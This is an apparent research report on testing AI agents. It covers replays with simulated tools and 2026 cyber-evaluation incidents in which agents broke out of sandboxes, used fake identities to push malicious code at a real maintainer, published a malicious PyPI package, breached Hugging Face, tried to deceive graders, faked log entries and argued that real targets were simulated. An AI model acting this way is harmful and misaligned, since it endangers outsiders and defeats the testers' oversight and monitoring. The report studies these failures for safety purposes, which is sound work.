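A chat reply is only text, but one turn of a coding agent's work can include hundreds of tool calls. The new model may run a command that the old one never ran, so there is no recorded response to give it. Testers can't simply run the command either, because the files and servers have changed since the original conversation, and an untested agent with live access could leak or destroy data.

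*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a common compromise in customer service. Tools that only read information can stay live, while tools that change something return invented responses in the correct format. The simulation ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught faulty tool calls, but it couldn't test delays, side effects or anything that depends on stored records. For example, a simulated refund tool might approve the same refund twice when the real one would reject the second request.

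OpenAI tried to preserve more of the original situation. It took about 120,000 records of its own employees using Codex, its coding agent, with GPT-5.4. It then had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each, while GPT-5.4 played the tools with four aids:

- **The original record.** A repeated command gets the same response as before, and a similar one gets a plausible variation. This also reproduces outages, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
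- **The code as it stood at the time.** Commands that need no network or other outside resources can really run, inside an isolated copy.
- **A database of past commands and responses.** The simulator can look up what a tool's output usually looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can check what a request would probably have returned.

Suppose GPT-5.5 runs the project's tests, searches an internal wiki and then uploads its changes to a shared server. The tests can run for real in the isolated copy. The simulator can look up the wiki page, but it has to invent the server's confirmation, and nothing reaches the server.

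To measure realism, the researchers gave another copy of GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. A perfect simulation would fool this judge half the time. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

This large improvement shows only that this judge couldn't tell the difference. The same model simulated the tools, so it may have missed its own typical mistakes. A simulated response can also be plausible but wrong. If the simulator reports that a failing program passed its tests, the transcript looks normal but can't show whether the agent would have hidden the failure.

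Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. The forecasts for GPT-5.5 were higher in most categories. OpenAI has kept using the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, has a section of forecasts from internal Codex sessions.

Another measure of realism is how often a model classifies transcripts as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

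### Realistic surroundings for invented tasks

The UK's AISI worked on making simulations more realistic without a company's user data. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, from April 2026, builds on Petri, an open-source program in which one model plays the user and the tools for another. Petri's simulations often contained suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses. AISI therefore studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to Anthropic's servers, and copied the agent's tools and the way it manages information.

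To check the result, the researchers summarised the tasks in records of AISI staff using Claude Code and ran the same tasks in the simulation. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the others did worse than chance.

This result covers ordinary coding tasks. UK AISI built the simulation to test whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and models could still tell those scenarios from real use, often because the stakes were unusually high. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a later round in which newer models, including Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, could all reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. Copying a product's tools can make the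 simulated environment convincing, but it doesn't make an invented task look ordinary.

### One act in ten million

Replays work well for common behaviours. If a model invents tool results in 200 of every 100,000 turns, a replay of 100,000 turns will contain about 200 cases. Chance typically shifts that count by √200, or about 14 cases (7%).

Now suppose that the model also does something disastrous, such as deleting a customer's backups, once in ten million turns. The chance that 100,000 replayed turns include at least one case is

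1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ 0.01

so 99 replays in 100 would find nothing. By the rule of three, a clean replay shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the true rate. If the service handles a billion turns a day, the model would delete backups about 100 times a day, but the clean replay would be consistent with up to 30,000.

The forecast would be of little use. If a replay contained no cases, the formula would give 0.5 per 100,000, which is 50 times too high. One replay in 100 would contain a case, and the formula would then give 1.5 per 100,000, which is 150 times too high.

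A company would need to replay 30 million turns for a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once, and a billion to measure its rate to within about 10%. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, those 30 million turns will produce about 300 false alarms and three real cases, and someone will have to tell them apart.

OpenAI acknowledges that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages and recommends adversarial tests for those. The paper also suggests a form of importance sampling, in which testers would replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes LASER, a tool that helps find the data most worth checking. Such targeting could make the search much more efficient, but only if the old conversations include some in which the new model would commit the act.

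UK AISI studies rare acts differently. It gives a model the record of a sabotage attempt already under way and checks whether the model continues it. Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, and Opus 4.7 never did. Converting the 7% into a real-world rate would require multiplying it by how often such attempts begin, which nobody can measure.

### New users and new tasks

A replay uses past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour, but people may ask the new model for different things. The researchers mainly reply that changes in users' messages caused much less error than the simulated environment did. They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, and they recommend using the most recent data.

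OpenAI also tested much older data from WildChat, a public collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. This is surprisingly accurate for conversations about two years old, and it means outside researchers can make rough forecasts without access to OpenAI's records.

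Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. In the WildChat test, hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for dishonest behaviours from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's graders could also lose this evidence if future models learn to hide their intentions or write down less of their reasoning.

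These results come from models that people used in much the same way, mostly for chat. Someone who asked GPT-5.2 to write a short program might ask a much more capable agent to move a company's whole database overnight, and give it the administrator's password. No old conversation contains that request, so replaying more of them won't show what the agent would do with the password. The researchers say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do or have access to.

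## Agent tests of 2026 that reached real people and systems

Testers can use a staged environment to test new agent capabilities that past conversations reveal little about. For computer attacks, they usually run a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a machine on a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of secret data, the flag. To measure the most a model can do, testers generally switch off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public version.

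In 2026, agents in several of these exercises acted against people and companies outside the test. In one case the testers had deliberately left internet access open, and in others someone had left it open by mistake. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the barrier blocking that access.

### An open connection at the UK's AI Security Institute

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI compared a new cyber range with an older one by running seven models on them 122 times in total. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. In a statement about its models' part in the test, OpenAI (2026) adds that the instructions listed the networks to attack and several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

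In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project as a step towards solving the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

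The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance. The maintainer was in effect the last safeguard, like the safety driver in Tempe, but unlike the driver had never agreed to the role.

AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code change and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July.

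AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages might not hold even in a repeat of the same test, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and accounts that later agents found and used. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent used an access token that another company's agent had left online. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that their actions were real.

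### Connections left open by mistake

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents to become known.

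In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real website and broke into it. It took login details and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. OpenAI reports that one of its models, in another of Irregular's exercises, broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target.

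In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.

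In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic found none of this while the tests were running. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and searched 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access. By the end of July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed a set of runs, so the January incident emerged only in August, when staff were gathering records for an outside investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other cases as serious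 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a series of experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

OpenAI meant its test to be isolated. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a particular software flaw. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access and got the software it needed to install from an internal server running a commercial program called Artifactory. The agents used this server to communicate with one another, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

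METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

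The agents found Hugging Face login details that users had left exposed online, and used them together with flaws in the platform. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR concluded that the agents attacked a real company mainly to find out how ExploitGym scored their work. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting those flags.

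OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to stop them. During training in May, agents began leaving one another notes on the Artifactory server, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The volume of traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It rebuilt the server, blocked the route they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

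The main attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, after another alert on its own systems, OpenAI first found evidence that its agents were responsible.

### Causes

The incidents have several causes in common, although they contributed in different ways.

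| Cause | AISI | Irregular's exercises | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access granted so that agents could work | Open internet | None intended | Server for installing software |
| Misconfiguration | Wrong instructions in some runs | Internet left on by mistake | Agents instead exploited unknown flaws |
| No permitted solution | Agents in some runs wrongly believed this | Agents could not reach some targets | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks |
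| No effective live monitoring | General security alerts only | Nobody noticed during the runs | Alerts came, but the June run continued |
| Outdated view of the risk | Open access had seemed acceptable with earlier models | Testers relied on one barrier | Tests resumed after a partial repair |

The evidence about impossible tasks is the most detailed. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Time may explain some of this difference, because agents work longer on hard tasks and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to join the board. Agents can also go outside the test when a task is possible, as they did in some of AISI's runs even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended.

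Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* had described a similar pattern before the summer. In its experiments, agents with ordinary tasks met obstacles such as "access denied" errors and decided on their own to use a cyberattack to finish the job. The prompts included the kind of encouragement developers often use, such as telling the agent that its task was urgent.

Testers also kept relying on judgements they had made about weaker models. AISI acknowledges that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. On 21 July, four days before its test began, AISI had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was evidence that agents would not keep to the methods their testers intended, although cheating in an exercise is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

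### The argument over permissive tests

Evaluators defend tests with open internet access and few safeguards by arguing that they need to know what a model can do before the public gets it. Criminals will use the internet and try to get round the classifiers, so a test that blocks the internet and keeps the classifiers on could underestimate the danger. Developers also use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. AISI argues that its incident revealed the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, before more capable models were in wide use.

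Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* argues that testers create the conditions for misconduct when they give cyber agents internet access and rely on prompts to contain them. Willison (2026), a software developer, described the incident as the institute accidentally attacking other companies, which places responsibility with the people who ran the test. Out-Law reports that some commentators questioned whether it was a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. This is unlikely in the OpenAI case at least, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

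The critics are largely right about AISI's test. AISI designed it to compare two cyber ranges and learned how agents treat strangers only by accident, with a real maintainer bearing the consequences. The need to measure hacking ability justifies switching off classifiers and perhaps letting agents download tools, but not letting them write to anyone on the internet while nobody is watching.

The criticism applies less well to OpenAI, which had not relied on prompts alone. Its sandboxes had no direct internet access, and the agents defeated a technical barrier. The case still supports the critics' doubts about prompts. METR found that many agents spent days trying to get round a clear instruction to use only the intended flaw.

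### What the testers changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is giving its cyber ranges the detailed network controls that its other tests already had. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and it will check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

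- The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation.
- Before testing begins, the model itself should try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers should confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope.

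Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"). In Anthropic's own incidents, the claim was false and gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. An instruction still applies if someone has left the connection on.

METR notes that it can be hard to determine whether a software flaw is exploitable at all, which makes the solvability check difficult for some tasks. If testers keep only tasks that someone has already solved, they remove a major cause of misbehaviour, but they also lose the tasks that would show whether a model can do something no one has done before.

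OpenAI now uses two independent layers of network controls to block high-risk tests from reaching the internet, directly or through other systems. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which covers agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

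An agent's reasoning can mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but another set, which reviews reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

The record of an agent's actions may not be reliable either. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained commands or results that agents had faked. These all appeared to be small trials of the technique. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Testers can depend less on either kind of record by also monitoring network traffic from outside the agent's reach.

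### Who investigates

A company whose test goes wrong has an interest in how the public understands the failure. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants these investigations to establish what drove an agent's behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced it.

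METR's investigation at OpenAI was narrower than that. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which excluded the earlier training incidents and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

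The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deception by its own analysis agents. It also says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of the report's wording. The main facts are still well supported, since METR had the agents' messages and OpenAI had already admitted the attack, but METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain.

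Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of the company's four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides consent.

Testers get all this access only if the companies grant it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to give AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing. According to unnamed sources quoted by the Financial Times, this caused concern at AISI and in the British government.

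### Realism against containment

Realism conflicts with containment in all these tests. A narrow channel for approved software is a compromise between the two, but agents used one such channel, OpenAI's Artifactory server, to reach the whole internet.

Monitoring a connection reduces the danger, but the monitor has to be extremely reliable when a test runs many times. If testers run an exercise 1,000 times with an agent that tries to act outside it in 20% of runs, about the rate for Mythos 5 at AISI, a monitor that stops 99% of these attempts would miss two of the 200. For the chance of missing any of them to be about 1%, the monitor could miss only one attempt in 20,000 on average. By the rule of three, testers would have to see it stop about 60,000 attempts without a miss to show that it was this reliable. Even then, the result would apply only to agents no better at evading monitors than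 those in the trial.

For tests of hacking ability, testers can often avoid the need for an internet connection by copying the tools an agent is likely to need into the sandbox beforehand. The agent may then do somewhat worse than a real attacker who can search for anything, so the result is more likely to understate its ability. Testing how an agent treats outsiders requires putting outsiders within its reach. To avoid endangering anyone, testers must simulate those outsiders, but an agent that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

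## Re-running the 2026 incidents in simulation

Testers rarely have records of real misbehaviour, so they can seldom check whether an agent misbehaves in simulation as it would in the real world. But AISI and Anthropic had transcripts from the 2026 incidents, in which models attacked real people and companies. They could therefore restart a model from the moment before an attack, change the evidence it saw, and let it continue in a simulation where it could hurt nobody.

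Earlier tests had given little warning of the incidents. The system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company had never run a test in which a hacking exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

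### Editing the evidence

A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to change what the model knew. They started from the transcript in which Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's open-source project, and generated a summary at the point just before the model submitted the code.

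The original summary misleadingly called real people "personas", so the researchers first made such wording neutral. They then applied up to 16 edits, each adding a fact the model could have learned earlier. The edits stated, for example, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the attack would affect real people, that it wouldn't reach the flag, and that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets.

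Mythos 5 then resumed its task for up to 50 turns. Another model invented plausible responses to its commands, based on the original transcript, and nothing reached the internet. The researchers ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to all 16. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summary and asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

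After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but it went on attacking just as often. With all 16 edits, it continued in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared an attack. If the runs were independent, the true rate at which it continues under these conditions is probably at least 89%.

The researchers next added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo anything it had already done to the maintainers. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%). This direct order worked much better than only listing the maintainers as out of scope.

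The edited summary was contradictory, because it still listed the attack among the model's next steps. Agents can encounter contradictory notes in real work too, and a careful agent would resolve the contradiction before attacking anyone. But the result is better evidence of whether Mythos 5 would abandon an attack it had already begun than of how often it would start one.

### What models say and what they do

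Models other than Mythos 5 also acted against their own answers. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models in the same situation, and all of them consistently answered that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but the other six frequently did.

The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. A model that is unsure whether the maintainer exists may still say that an attack would do harm, so asking about harm may exaggerate the other models' inconsistency.

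Anthropic's robot experiments found a similar contrast between written answers and actions, but the models in those experiments often misjudged what was in front of them. Here the model read the same summary in both cases. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training to behave well may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't test this because they didn't have details of the training.

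A simpler possibility is that the question makes the model consider a harm it would otherwise overlook. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If inattention were the whole problem, software could ask an agent about possible harm before each risky step.

Anthropic's results suggest that this would not be enough. Its researchers interrupted Mythos 5 at various points in the PyPI incident, in which it had published a malicious software package. When it admitted that its actions might do real harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

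### What made the models stop

Anthropic's researchers also re-ran its models from chosen points in the incidents with altered evidence, a method they call resampling. In one experiment, they restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs with or without these signs.

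This changed only when the researchers added an unambiguous line to a command's output, saying that the server was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated service to use instead.

The timing of a reminder also affected whether the model stopped. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one more turn since then, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without the reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent actions create a kind of momentum.

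Other models responded to different evidence. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged access. It acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and in about 67% when the researchers added a registration record showing a long-established business. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Testing only whether Opus 4.7 believed its surroundings were real would have missed the effect of these two messages.

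The internal research model stopped its real attack when it recognised a company's name. In replays of up to ten actions from that moment, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic thinks this suggests the real outcome may have been lucky, although a small chance of stopping at each step could still have led the model to stop eventually. The replay may also have been inaccurate, and one real outcome isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

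### From one transcript to many scenarios

Replays start with an attack already under way, so both organisations also built new simulated exercises to measure how often models would begin one. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios, each with an authorised target and a summary of failed attempts to break into it. They recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Anthropic used tasks that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

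| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not reported |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore have attacked. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

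The real incident provides a rough check on the ranking. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of its real runs at AISI and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, so the simulation put these two models in the right order. The simulated rate of 60% may not be a good estimate of the real rate, because the simulated runs all began after repeated failure, which encourages this behaviour, and the real count included other kinds of out-of-scope action.

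Anthropic also built a simplified copy of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack in it. This result can't show whether the copy is accurate, because OpenAI's models carried out the real attack, and checking would require running those models in the copy.

### Where the two sets of results disagree

In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos 5 stopped attacking by its chosen route when it was told plainly that the target was real. In AISI's experiment, it read several such statements and still attacked in every run. The two teams replayed different incidents at different stages. Anthropic intervened before the model had committed to its plan, while AISI's summary described an attack already in progress. Anthropic also put its statement in the latest command output, whereas AISI's edits were scattered through long notes.

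The momentum effect could explain why the edits failed, since the model had up to 50 turns to drift back to its plan. But it fits poorly with AISI's other result, because the model obeyed the order not to attack in 22 of 25 runs over the same number of turns. A specific prohibition like AISI's, which named the people the model had to leave alone, may last longer than a general reminder like Anthropic's, but showing this would require trying both in the same replay.

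The disagreement over newer models is larger. Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 100 times as often in Anthropic's exercises as in AISI's. Anthropic's definition of harm was broader, its tasks had no permitted solution, and the model running its simulation tried to provoke misconduct. Each figure could be a fair measurement of its own exercise, but a company can't use either to determine how often the model would attack a stranger in ordinary work.

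In AISI's tests, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code when they began an exercise themselves, but they often continued an unfinished attack inherited from Mythos 5. A deployed agent could face the same situation when it takes over another agent's notes, and a test that always starts from the beginning would miss this danger.

### Better training or better recognition

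Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's investigation, published the same day, both found that Claude models released after Mythos 5 misbehaved less. The main disagreement, described in XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), is over why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised the test.

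Some of the evidence for the effect of training comes from a separate set of 12 simulated scenarios. A grader scored how much each model distorted the evidence to justify its preferred action, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5's score also fell during its own training, from about 4.4 to 1.7. Anthropic found that more training exercises aimed at good behaviour lowered the score.

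Training can change this kind of conduct. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how it was scored. In the Hugging Face copy, that variant attacked in 38% of runs, while the ordinary version attacked in none. But the improvement across released models was uneven. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 22% of runs, a lower rate than the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 behaved unusually badly, so its successors could improve on it and still do worse than some earlier models.

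Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Later Claude models raised the possibility much more often, and this suspicion generally led them not to attack. The trend had begun earlier. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* described Mythos Preview as apparently more evaluation-aware than Opus 4.6.

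A rough calculation shows how much recognition alone would have to explain. Assume that a newer model never attacks when it recognises the test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. If r is the share of runs in which it recognises the test, then

new attack rate = (1 − r) × old attack rate

For Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios, the rates are 0.3% and 60%, so r would have to be 99.5%. In Anthropic's exercises, the rates are 33% and 82%, so r would have to be only about 60%. Recognition could therefore fairly easily explain the improvement in Anthropic's exercises, but it could explain the improvement in AISI's scenarios only if Mythos 5.1 recognised almost every test. Nobody can rule that out from the model's written reasoning alone, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

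Anthropic's scenarios for measuring biased reasoning can't settle the question either, because they were simulations too. If training made Opus 5 better at recognising simulations, that would also have lowered its score. Researchers could learn more by suppressing the newer models' reasoning about being tested, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with earlier models, and checking whether the attacks return.

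### When recognition makes a model look worse

A model may behave unusually well if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but unusually badly if it only thinks its targets are fake. The same model can hold both beliefs, so whether a simulation understates or overstates dangerous behaviour depends on what the model has recognised.

UK AISI ran GPT-6 Astra through the simulated attack scenarios before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unsanctioned activity for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other models.

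For this reason the researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident, but kept it in the 100-scenario test with a warning. Its 32% attack rate might mean that it is willing to harm strangers, or that it thought there was no one to harm. The second explanation wouldn't fully excuse the attacks, since they were outside its instructions even within the simulation. Astra also reasoned about possible real-world consequences in 99% of its attacking runs, compared with 40% for Mythos 5.

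Anthropic's exercises have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that its models did severe harm only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. Some of these conclusions may have been reasonable, because another language model had written the people's messages.

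### Taking the real world for a test

In the original incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and described real systems as simulated. They often had enough evidence to tell that the systems were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands from the PyPI incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from only 1%.

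The internal research model made the same mistake after a long investigation. It tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic's researchers re-ran this deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. It went wrong despite investigating carefully because it treated weak signs of simulation as decisive and explained away better evidence that the internet was real.

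Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such files. Another relied on the year being 2026, although that was the actual year. Some arguments were circular. In one, the model reasoned that a fair exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer it wanted to attack must be part of the exercise. In one variation, the model took agreement between independent sources as a sign of an elaborate simulation, so almost no evidence could have changed its conclusion.

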